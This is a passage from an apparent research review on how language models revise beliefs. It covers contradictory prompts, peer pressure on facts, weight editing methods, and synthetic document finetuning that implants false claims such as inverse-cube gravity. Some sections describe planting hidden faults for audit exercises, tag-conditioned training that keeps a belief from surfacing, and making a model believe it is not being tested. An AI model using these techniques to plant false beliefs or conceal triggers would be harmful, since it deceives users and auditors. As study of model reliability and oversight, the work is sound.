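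Some models may have misread the label, but models also fail when the prompt explicitly lets them report a conflict. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), the models could either infer how two objects were related or say that the given relations were inconsistent. GPT-4o recognised the inconsistency in 15 percent of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58 percent and o4-mini in 99 percent.

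A model may also be able to find a contradiction but not look for one unless asked. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) added a contradictory sentence to tax problems, for example that a couple filed jointly in a year when they also filed separately. The models could return a tax bill or decline to answer. The four most accurate models (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5) declined at most 15 percent of the 108 contradictory cases, and in 63 to 76 percent they gave roughly the correct answer to the original problem. When asked only to check the facts, the same models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions.

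When a fact such as the taxpayer's income was missing, however, the models gave the original answer less than 2 percent of the time. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a model given two contradictory values can use one of them and carry on, whereas a missing fact leaves a gap in the calculation. They recorded only the final answers, so they could not check this explanation against the models' reasoning.

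*Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) reports that models also make the opposite mistake, treating statements as contradictions when the truth of each depends on the others in an unresolved circle.

None of these results suggests that the models reasoned by explosion, which would have given them equal grounds for answering "True" and "False" and justified any tax bill equally well. Most drew the conclusion they would have drawn without the extra premise. This resembles reasoning from one maximal consistent subset of the premises and ignoring the other such subsets. The danger is that a model would give the pharmacist a definite answer about addiction without mentioning that her notes conflict.

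These tests are only indirect evidence about explosion, because the chain and tax questions are about the subject of the contradiction. A direct test would give a model the four notes and ask when the clinic opens, then ask again without the note that causes the conflict. The closest evidence that a conflict can spread is from *AGM-Bench*, where models dropped unrelated beliefs, but dropping the belief that the clinic opens at nine is different from concluding that it doesn't open then.

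### Premises that contradict stored knowledge

The premises of a synthetic scenario are easy for a model to accept because they probably have little to do with anything it learned in training. A premise that conflicts with knowledge stored in the weights is harder to accept. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, a model must set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France but still use the stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

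Their main test used cause and effect. Each prompt told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked whether some event causes some other event. Guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking gave these results:

| The premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats stored knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90 to 100 percent |
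| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | About 60 to 75 percent |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50 percent |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

Finetuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90 percent but barely helped with contradictions. Llama 3.1 8B showed similar trends, except that finetuning made it worse at ignoring irrelevant premises.

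Yamin and colleagues suspected that commercial models stick to stored facts partly because developers train them to be factual, so they trained small networks from scratch on invented facts. Finetuning these networks on counterfactual questions caused the opposite problem. The networks learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned and never became good at ignoring an irrelevant premise. Accuracy approached 100 percent when the counterfactual questions were part of the original training.

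The low scores on contradictions are partly due to a problem with the questions. Someone told to assume that rain makes deserts expand could reasonably reply that heavy rain would still rot the cacti. The prompt didn't specify how much other knowledge to give up, and it invited the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context". Hase and colleagues raised the same problem with model editing.

Models do much better when the prompt contains every premise they need. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2026) is a set of Japanese syllogisms whose valid conclusions conflict with common beliefs. GPT-4o scored about 80 percent, Qwen3-32B about 99 percent and GPT-5-mini up to 99.7 percent. Reasoning models can evidently follow an argument to a conclusion that contradicts what they have learned. The Eiffel Tower question also requires them to decide which stored facts still apply, an ability the syllogisms don't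 test.

### Which beliefs withstand pressure

Misleading context can make a model answer a question wrongly even when it otherwise always gets it right. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent when they added misleading context. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until a group of simulated peers agreed on Jacob Palis.

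They thought that a belief would hold up better if the model also knew related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. To test this, they built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight "neighbour" questions on prerequisites, implications and associated topics. Their score for a fact is

S = p₀ · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding frequencies for the question's m neighbours. If a model always gets the main question right but answers its two neighbours correctly 90 and 40 percent of the time, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

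The researchers took facts that each model answered correctly every time and compared the highest-scoring 35 percent with the lowest-scoring 35 percent. The table shows how much accuracy fell under peer pressure.

| Model | Highest-scoring facts | Lowest-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 percent | 25.7 percent |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.6 percent | 28.8 percent |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking | 11.3 percent | 22.6 percent |
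| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 percent | 28.3 percent |

The score helps predict which beliefs will hold, and it adds information that repeating the main question would miss. But the well-connected beliefs were still quite vulnerable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect false beliefs to be hardest to maintain where they conflict with many others, and these results fit the idea that related knowledge protects a belief. The gap between the two groups showed no clear trend with size in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, so there is no sign that larger models in this range benefit more from related knowledge.

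Asking the models to reason step by step sometimes made them more likely to give in. Asking them to reconsider their answer in a second turn helped in nearly every setting. A single peer who gave the right answer also helped, as it did in Solomon Asch's experiments on human conformity.

Despite its name, "neighbour consistency" measures whether the related answers are correct, not just whether they agree. A model with a coherent but false theory, such as inverse-cube gravity, would therefore get a low score. A model should also resist pressure only when its belief is true. Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer regardless of the surrounding text, which roughly doubled its accuracy under pressure on newly learned facts. They warn that the same training could make a false belief harder to correct.

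### What happens when the prompt is gone

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in belief as a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where y is the model's answer to a question x, c is the text it has read beforehand, and ∅ means no such text. It defines a shift in behaviour the same way, except that y is the model's choice of action.

In a prompt test the weights never change, so a new conversation without the claim c restores exactly the probabilities the model had at the start. If a pharmacist persuades a model that a drug is an opioid, the revision won't carry over to a colleague's new conversation. Software can save the claim and insert it into later prompts, but the model still has to read it each time. Making the claim last without the text requires changing the weights, for example by training the model to believe facts placed in its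 prompt.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the model believed the premise, even while reading it. People can work out where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy without doubting that Paris is in France. A model that answers "Italy" may be doing the same, and a model that refuses a premise may have good reason to distrust it. Researchers have to see what the model does when nobody has asked it to assume anything to tell supposition from belief.

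## Experiments on weights: editing a single fact

Model editing puts a claim in the weights instead of the prompt, so the model gives the new answer in every later conversation. Most studies edit facts about named people and things, then check the model's answers to other questions.

### How a targeted edit works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention component, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward network, which processes each word on its own. Researchers find the layers that matter for a fact by causal tracing, in which they replace the activations at one layer and measure how much the model's answer changes. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a few feed-forward networks in intermediate layers had the largest effects on the answer.

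Editing methods treat the last weight matrix in such a network, W, as a kind of lookup table:

W k = v

The key k is a list of activations that represents the subject, and the value v carries what the model retrieves about it. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, give the example of making a model complete "Chrome was developed by" with "Apple" instead of "Google":

1. Record the key at the last piece of the word "Chrome", averaged over several preceding texts.
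2. Search for a change in the activations at that point that makes "Apple" the likely answer. This gives a new value, v*.
3. Solve for a weight change Δ such that (W + Δ)k = v*.

Write r for v* − v, the change needed in the value. The smallest weight change that works is

Δ = r kᵀ / (k · k)

where r kᵀ is the matrix of products of each number in r with each number in k. But W also handles every other subject. For a subject with key k′, the retrieved value changes by

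Δk′ = r (k · k′) / (k · k)

So the edit also changes what the model retrieves about other subjects, in proportion to how much their keys overlap with k. If the drug's key in the clinic example is (1, 0) and the clinic's key is (0.6, 0.8), changing the drug's class adds 60 percent of r to whatever the model retrieves about the clinic, which might change the opening hours it gives. The arithmetic is the same for real keys, which have thousands of numbers.

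MEMIT, a method from 2023, solves for many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit, from 2025, builds on MEMIT and adds protection for other knowledge. It collects keys K₀ for a sample of other facts and allows only weight changes for which ΔK₀ = 0. In the example, this means removing the part of the drug's key that overlaps with the clinic's, which leaves (0.64, −0.48), and using

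Δ = r (0.64, −0.48) / 0.64

This still gives r when applied to the drug's key, so the edit works, and it gives zero when applied to the clinic's key, so the opening hours don't change. In practice almost every direction gets some use, so AlphaEdit treats rarely used ones as free. It doesn't guarantee that facts outside its sample will stay the same.

SUIT, Park and colleagues' own method, also strips the key of features that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun. In their measurements, these shared features accounted for 46 percent of the effect on the edited prompts with AlphaEdit and less than half a percent with SUIT.

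These calculations specify one answer to change and, at most, a set of answers to protect. They do not account for the consequences of the new fact.

### Alice's father and Alice's mother

RippleEdits, a benchmark that Roi Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, tests those consequences. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a family example in which an edit makes a man called Carol the father of Alice. If Carol's wife is Mary, the model should presumably name Mary as Alice's mother. The table adapts the benchmark's six tests to this family and gives the share of correct answers that Park and colleagues found across 100 separate edits.

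| Test | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Alice's mother? | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Compositionality I | Where was Alice's father born? | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Compositionality II | Who is the father of Bob's wife? (Bob's wife is Alice.) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the father of Ally, as friends call her? | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
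| Preservation | After an edit gives Alice a new brother, who are her other siblings? | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relation specificity | What is Alice's job? | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With AlphaEdit and SUIT, the model learns the new fact and retains the old siblings, but it gets Alice's mother right at most about a quarter of the time. The zeros for Compositionality II may arise because the question never contains the name "Alice" and so doesn't activate the edited key.

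*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a preservation score of 1.00 in every condition it tested, but these scores are less impressive than they look because the test covers only relations that can have several answers. The paper warns that the benchmark evaluates only edits that pass an initial check. In its own experiments, between 18 and 99 edits out of 100 passed, so small differences between methods mean little.

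The lookup-table picture suggests why relation specificity is a harder test. When a sentence begins with Alice's name, the key for Alice is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about her father or her job, so AlphaEdit can't protect that key without blocking the edit.

The low scores on consequences may also be slightly unfair. Dong and colleagues point out that the benchmark takes intermediate facts from an outside database. If a model places a university in a different city than the database does, it can reason correctly from an edit about someone's education and still be marked wrong on the location.

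### Comparison with an exact Bayesian agent

In 2024, Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by building an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, an online database, and made some depend on others, so that a person's place of education affected their likely occupation. They generated a corpus of 204 million word pieces and trained a model with 83 million weights only on this text. The model memorised over 90 percent of the facts.

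They fitted a Bayesian agent to the same text. If school o appears n(o) times after a person's name, the agent's probability for that school is

P(o) = (1 + n(o)) / Σ (1 + n)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. An edit counts as extra sightings of the new fact, either 1,000 or just enough to bring its probability to 95 percent. The agent's probability for an occupation is then an average over schools:

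P(job) = Σ P(job | school) · P(school)

Suppose there are only two schools, the text names a woman's old school nine times, and the edit adds 1,000 sightings of the new one. The new school gets a probability of 1,001/1,011, or 0.99. If 80 percent of the new school's graduates are politicians but only 10 percent of the old school's are, the probability that she is a politician becomes about 0.79.

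Hase and colleagues edited the model by finetuning it with a very small weight change. The model then gave the edited fact correctly every time, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when an edit changed the Bayesian agent's answer to a dependent question, the model's answer matched the agent's new one 1 percent of the time. Before the edits, their answers had matched on 97 percent of these questions, so the model had probably kept its old answers. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The agent's best guess for her occupation moved from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's did not.

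This is almost pure isolation, though only for one editing method and a tiny model. The model also assigned incoherent probabilities to sentences with "and", "or" and "not", but it did so before editing too.

### What should the edited model believe?

The Bayesian comparison works because Hase and colleagues decided in advance which facts depend on which. Real models have no such list, and several of the paper's twelve open problems concern what an edit should do when it conflicts with existing beliefs.

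The right response to a new fact depends on background beliefs. Seeing a green apple is very weak evidence that all ravens are black, because the apple is one more thing that is neither black nor a raven. How weak depends on how many unseen objects one thinks there are. If the apple was the last unseen object in the world and every raven so far was black, then seeing it proves that all ravens are black. So an odd answer after an edit may follow reasonably from something else the model believes, and evaluators rarely check for that.

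Another is that an edit may fit many possible worlds, as in the example of Obama and Trudeau as compatriots. Dong and colleagues found the same ambiguity in family relations. If an edit makes two people siblings, either one could be assigned the other's father, and logic doesn't determine which.

Hase and colleagues also doubt that models have learned any procedure for revising beliefs. Training rewards a model for predicting a fixed body of text, and later for giving answers that match fixed human judgements. Neither task requires the model to take in a new fact and work out what else must change. A few training steps that make one answer more likely are therefore unlikely to make the model revise its other answers. However, finetuned models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, which is some evidence against this view.

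Finally, a language model may be more like a simulator of many agents than a single agent. It learned from text by people who disagreed, and an edit doesn't specify whose belief to change. A new fact might then appear when the model writes as one speaker but not as another. Training on human ratings pushes models towards one truthful view, but nobody knows how far. When an edit fails to spread, the cause could be the editing method, the model's inability to keep its beliefs consistent, or the lack of a single set of beliefs that the model maintains.

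I find the missing procedure the most convincing explanation for the benchmark results.

Models do better when they are given the new fact as text. In *COMPKE*, Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025) tested methods on questions such as where two films were both shot, after an edit had added filming locations to one of them. MeLLo, which stores edits outside the model and retrieves them when needed, scored 39 percent with GPT-4o-mini but only 4 percent with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. So applying a new fact to related questions seems to require reasoning, which a weight change alone does not supply.

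### Writing in the consequences

ChainEdit works out what else an edit implies before making it. Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for patterns that link one relation to others, found 3,120 candidate rules, and had a language model judge which ones hold generally. One rule is that if O is the father of S, then O's spouse is the mother of S. When an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, ChainEdit prompts the model to complete "The spouse of Carol is". The model answers "Mary", and ChainEdit writes both facts into the weights together, that Carol is Alice's father and that Mary is Alice's mother.

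On Llama 3 8B, this raised the score for logical generalization from 18.6 to 58.7 percent with MEMIT and from 19.2 to 65.5 percent with ordinary finetuning. The success rate of the original MEMIT edits fell from 99.8 to 90.0 percent, because MEMIT has trouble changing several facts about the same subject at once.

The gain is large, but the edited model has not learned to infer anything. ChainEdit finds only the consequences that its rules cover, so the others are not updated. It also copies the model's mistakes, so if the model is wrong about Carol's wife, the edited model will be wrong about Alice's mother too.

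Adding more facts to an edit also creates more opportunities for damage. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five editing methods a list of related facts to change along with each main edit. On GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, the methods changed an average of 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed, but the model also lost an average of 64.7 percent of the facts it had known and should have kept. AlphaEdit changed slightly more of the intended facts than average, but it also caused the model to lose more of the facts it should have kept.

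Their own method plans the new values for all the related facts together, before it changes any weights. It minimises

Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

where vᵢ is the planned value for fact i and oᵢ the answer it should produce. The α term discourages large changes, especially where a fact's key overlaps with one that needs protection (a high dᵢ). The β term discourages very different values for facts whose keys are close together (a high sᵢⱼ). If the planned values still don't produce the right answers, the method refuses the edit, which happened for 3.7 percent of requests.

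On Llama 3 8B, the method with both its α and β terms scored 72.1 percent on logical generalization, compared with 60.5 for AlphaEdit, and 63.8 percent on preservation, compared with 41.4. These scores are not comparable with Park and colleagues' because every method here edited the related facts directly and the edits accumulated. Removing the α term lowered preservation by 19 points and hardly affected logical generalization, while removing the β term lowered logical generalization by 11 points.

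### Changes with no visible connection

Editing one fact can also corrupt a model's answers about unrelated facts. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, mapped these side effects in early models with about 100 million weights. They reversed a model's answer to each of 10,444 true-or-false claims in turn and drew an arrow from that claim to every other claim whose answer changed, producing what they called a belief graph.

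The graph had 1.9 million arrows, about 1.7 percent of all possible ones, and every claim had at least one. The researchers saw no reason why particular claims were connected, and wrote that the links looked "essentially random". The most harmful 5 percent of changes each made at least 211 correct answers wrong. The links did not form consistent chains. When changing A changed B, and changing B changed C, changing A changed C only 67 percent of the time, and 24 percent in a second set of claims. Answers that were already wrong changed more often than correct ones, so some arrows probably lead to guesses that any disturbance would have changed.

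The links look less random when measured inside the network. Baser and colleagues took the activations for two facts at a single intermediate layer and measured how closely they pointed in the same direction. This similarity predicted how much editing one fact would disturb the other, with rank correlations from about 0.70 to 0.92 across three models and five editing methods, including AlphaEdit. They chose the pairs to cover a wide range of disturbances, which tends to raise correlations. Still, the result helps explain how an edit about politics can change an answer about music. Parikh's axiom requires that revising one belief leave unchanged any beliefs that share no vocabulary with it, but a network may represent such beliefs similarly.

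*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) studies what happens to those representations. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues trained a small transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings, with facts about which entity lies one to four steps away from another. The model's activations also formed rings. They then used ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, to give one entity a false neighbour, which contradicts the other facts about its position.

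A false neighbour one step from the correct one lowered accuracy by about 2 points, but one two steps away lowered it by 67. Those losses were on relations that the method was supposed to preserve. Correcting a real mistake also cost about 22 points on average. To measure the distortion, Nishi and colleagues compared the distances between all pairs of entities before the edit (D) and after it (D*):

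R = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖

For the corrections, this number accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in accuracy. They call the effect representation shattering.

They found a milder version in Llama 3 8B, whose activations for the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to teach the model false facts about the calendar, for example that August comes eight months after January. The further the false answers were from the truth, the more the ring lost its shape and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

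These edits resemble Yudkowsky's "222 + 222 = 555", since each one makes an exception to a pattern the model has learned. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable mind's general machinery to expose such an exception. In these experiments, the edits damaged that machinery instead. The results are weak evidence about an AI that can check its beliefs against the world, because these models had no chance to detect the conflict and repair it.

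### Thousands of edits

Keeping a model up to date would take many edits, and the damage accumulates. Hase and colleagues found in 2021 that, on one set of questions, the share of other answers that stayed the same fell from 75 percent after one edit to 40 percent after ten in a row.

Park and colleagues tested longer sequences of edits on Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. Efficacy is how often the model produces the new answer, and generalization is how often it does so when the question is reworded. Specificity is how often it still answers correctly about similar subjects that were not edited.

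| Method and number of edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 1,000 | 76.2 percent | 74.0 percent | 28.2 percent |
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 | 97.3 percent | 88.7 percent | 31.0 percent |
| SUIT, 1,000 | 99.7 percent | 90.3 percent | 74.2 percent |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 | 89.7 percent | 69.4 percent | 12.8 percent |
| SUIT, 5,000 | 95.8 percent | 58.2 percent | 19.5 percent |

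AlphaEdit's perfect preservation after single edits does not last, though the scores depend a lot on the measure. If the model only has to rate the correct old answer above the edit's new one, specificity after 5,000 edits is 62 percent for AlphaEdit and 83 percent for SUIT. General ability held up much better than specific facts. After 1,000 edits, the average score on six standard language tests fell from 63.4 to 62.2 with AlphaEdit and to 63.0 with SUIT.

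How well editing works depends on the number of separate weight changes as well as the number of facts. When Park and colleagues made the same 1,000 edits one at a time, MEMIT's scores on Llama 3 fell to zero. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) finds that editing 10,000 facts in one batch still works well, but editing them in sequence works much worse. The total disturbance to the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, and only logarithmically if the method takes them into account. The paper's own method keeps the disturbance constant.

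*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. A model's general abilities depend heavily on these directions, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Protecting these directions kept models working through as many as 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) also reaches 20,000 edits, by choosing different layers for different facts. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that early edits can make later ones safer, provided the method includes a particular normalization step.

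Collapse therefore looks like an engineering problem that researchers are well on the way to solving. But these tests mainly check whether the model gives the new answers and keeps its old abilities. A model given 20,000 new facts could pass and still draw almost no conclusions from any of them.

### Which outcome dominates

After a single edit with AlphaEdit or SUIT, the main problem is isolation. The model repeats the new fact under different names and wordings but mostly keeps its old answers to questions that depend on that fact. AlphaEdit also does badly on deeper tests of belief. Collateral change is the main problem when edits accumulate without enough protection, or when a false fact breaks a tightly organised pattern such as the calendar. MEMIT shows both problems even after a single edit.

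Warranted propagation is common only when someone works out the consequences first and edits them in, as ChainEdit does. This is practical for family trees, where a short rule covers most cases. It is much harder for a claim such as "this drug is an opioid", because nobody can list everything it should change about labels, prescriptions, storage and advice to patients. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead places new facts in stories and trains the model to reason with them. Over five successive batches, the model forgot only a little of what it had learned earlier, and its score on a broad test of knowledge did not fall.

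## Experiments on training: documents that assert a false fact

Synthetic document finetuning is further training on machine-written documents from an imagined world in which a chosen claim is true. The developer describes that world instead of working out the claim's consequences and editing each one. The documents look like textbook pages, news reports or recipes, and are written as though the claim were an established fact.

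### How the method works

Slocum and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. Describe the false world in several paragraphs, with background, supporting reasoning and consequences. This answers some questions that a single edited sentence leaves open. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can settle whether Earth's year has a different length.
2. Ask a language model for kinds of document that could exist in that world, then for specific ideas, then for the documents themselves.
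3. Have it critique and revise each document.
4. Put a short tag at the start of each document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Finetune a finished chat model on the mixture.

The model learns by predicting each piece of a document from what comes before it. If x₁ … xₙ are the pieces, training lowers

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum leaves out the tag, so the model learns what tends to follow the tag but does not learn to write the tag itself. This is meant to teach the model the claim but keep it from mentioning the claim when the tag is absent.

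A typical run used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost roughly $80 to generate. The model usually came to believe the claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. When Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 but generated the documents from more kinds of prompt, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the claim much more in indirect tasks. So repetition can make a model recite a claim, but varied documents are needed for it to connect the claim to the rest of what it knows.

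### How far the belief should spread

Researchers mostly implant false beliefs to test models or the people who audit them, according to Sutradhar and Roger (2026) in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* In an audit exercise, one team builds a model with a hidden fault and another team tries to find it. Training on the documents gives the model the beliefs that cause the fault. Those beliefs must affect the model's behavior in many situations, but the model should otherwise look ordinary. If it keeps mentioning the subject of its training, the auditors will discover the training and learn little about their methods.

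A second use is to simulate a situation that researchers can't create in reality. For example, they might convince a model that it is not being tested, then see how it behaves. The belief has to affect the model's plans and survive some reflection, while leaving its goals and other beliefs unchanged. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is trained to lie about one subject and goes on to lie about others. Lying may really tend to spread, or the training method could have damaged the model. The experiment can't separate these explanations if the method damages unrelated beliefs anyway.

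Developers could also overwrite dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. The model would have to give the false version however someone asks, in any language, while staying correct about neighbouring science. The falsehood would have to spread widely within one subject and hardly at all outside it, which is probably the hardest combination of the three.

### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models hold such beliefs, a property they call belief depth. They chose 24 false claims in four classes, from easy to hard:

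| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Recent news |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

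Each claim was implanted in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote. The second was AlphaEdit, with the description of the false world split into single-sentence edits. The third was training on synthetic documents.

Belief depth has three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the claim when the prompt doesn't mention it, for instance when writing software or making a rough estimate only distantly related to it. Robustness is whether the model still holds to the claim when challenged. To test this, the researchers told models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The third part is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for things it learned normally.

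AlphaEdit did badly throughout, and its edits stayed isolated, as they do in simpler editing tests. Prompting generalized well, but the models often gave up the claims when challenged. Training on documents did well on both generality and resistance to challenge, except for some egregious claims. In the debates, models trained on documents often tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the invented world. They also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every training document was in English.

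For comparison, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false claim was true. It scored well on plain questions but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The document-trained models mostly stuck to the claim under such scrutiny, so their answers don't look like the pretending that a prompt produces.

The best predictor of how well training succeeded was the probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before training. On most tests, this probability accounted for around 60 percent of the variation across the 24 claims. The model's rating of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was less informative. A model's stated confidence therefore wouldn't be a very good guide to which of its beliefs training can overwrite.

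### The inverse-cube model

Newton's law makes the pull between two bodies proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. The implanted law makes it 1/r³, so doubling the distance cuts the pull to an eighth instead of a quarter. This one change conflicts with a great deal of astronomy. For a planet on a circular orbit that takes time T, a pull proportional to 1/rⁿ must equal the acceleration that keeps it on the circle, 4π²r/T². That gives

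T² ∝ rⁿ⁺¹

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Under Newton's law (n = 2), its year is 5.2 to the power 1.5, or about 12 Earth years, which is correct. Under the false law (n = 3), it is 5.2 squared, or about 27 Earth years. Someone who consistently believed the inverse-cube law would have to reject the known length of Jupiter's year or find some other force to explain it.

The trained model did neither thoroughly. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but called the law an error when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text.

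The models evidently retained the correct law of gravity in some form after training, and the request to criticise the text brought it back. The wording of the request may have contributed, since asking what is false in a text implies that something is, and the claim about gravity is the obvious candidate. But the same request usually failed to make models name the more plausible implanted claims, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

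This is much like Lewis's account of his beliefs about Princeton. The model uses one set of beliefs to solve problems and another to check for mistakes, and nothing forces it to reconcile them. In the terms of belief revision, the model added the new sentence without first removing what contradicted it. The contradiction did not cause an explosion. The new law changed some related beliefs, but the model could still use the belief that the law should have replaced.

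A developer who tested the model only on physics problems would conclude that the implant had worked, while one who asked it only for criticism would conclude that the implant had failed. In either case, a user could later ask the kind of question the developer had not tested.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable mind to correct false beliefs like this one, like the AI in their example that rediscovers the shape of the Earth. Slocum and colleagues ran two tests relevant to this prediction.

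In the first, they implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and encouraged it to question its own knowledge and look for contradictions. They varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps of thought or cutting it off at a fixed length. Longer reasoning had almost no effect on the model's belief in the claims. In one case the model noted that the common advice is to bake cakes at 350°F, but still settled on the implanted 450°F. It switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. These switches were usually from false to true when the implanted claim was egregious, but more often from true to false when it was plausible.

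In the second test, the researchers implanted six claims in models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. The effect was especially strong in GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested. It was trained on made-up conversations because OpenAI offered no way to train it on plain documents. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from the same amount of finetuning.

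Warning the models hardly helped either. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The models could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy when asked, but the notice weakened belief only in the egregious claims. Quoting famous or invented institutions in the documents, rather than none, also made no difference. These models nearly follow AGM's success postulate, under which a reasoner always accepts the newest information.

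Telling the model, in training conversations, to pretend that the false claims were true did stop it from believing them. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model answered normally. They think this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

The results partly fit the prediction. Claims that conflict with many others were the hardest to implant and the easiest to dislodge, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But belief in the false claims was no weaker in larger models, and reasoning did not expose it.

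These are limited tests of what a much more capable system would do. The reasoning stopped at 1,200 tokens, perhaps two pages, because beyond that Qwen3-32B only repeated itself. The model could also examine only its own thoughts, whereas the imagined scientist in the flat-Earth argument can watch ships and measure shadows. Training had probably never rewarded these models for doubting what they firmly believed, a limitation that Slocum and colleagues raise themselves and grant that future training might change. The results do show that a model can be able to pass many examinations and still fail to detect that its physics contradicts itself.

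### Related and unrelated beliefs

A smaller study, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, used truth probes to look at what else changes. It trained two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, on three of the egregious claims: bad baking advice, such as using frozen butter in batter; a report of a new dwarf planet in 2024; and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where on Earth they are calculated.

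For each claim the study used 20 "downstream" statements that the claim makes more likely, the negations of those statements, and 20 statements on other subjects. After the planet's discovery, for example, schools might be expected to update their science lessons. The probe took the average activations for true statements (μ₁) and for false ones (μ₀) and used the direction between them:

p = σ((μ₁ − μ₀) · h)

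Here h is the list of activations for a new statement, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average score before training and the change afterwards.

| Claim and statements | 3B before | 3B change | 8B before | 8B change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking: the claim itself | 0.27 | +0.53 | 0.09 | +0.38 |
| Baking: downstream | 0.48 | +0.27 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| Baking: negated | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
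| Planet: the claim itself | 0.94 | +0.05 | 0.85 | +0.09 |
| Planet: downstream | 0.82 | +0.05 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| Planet: negated | 0.38 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
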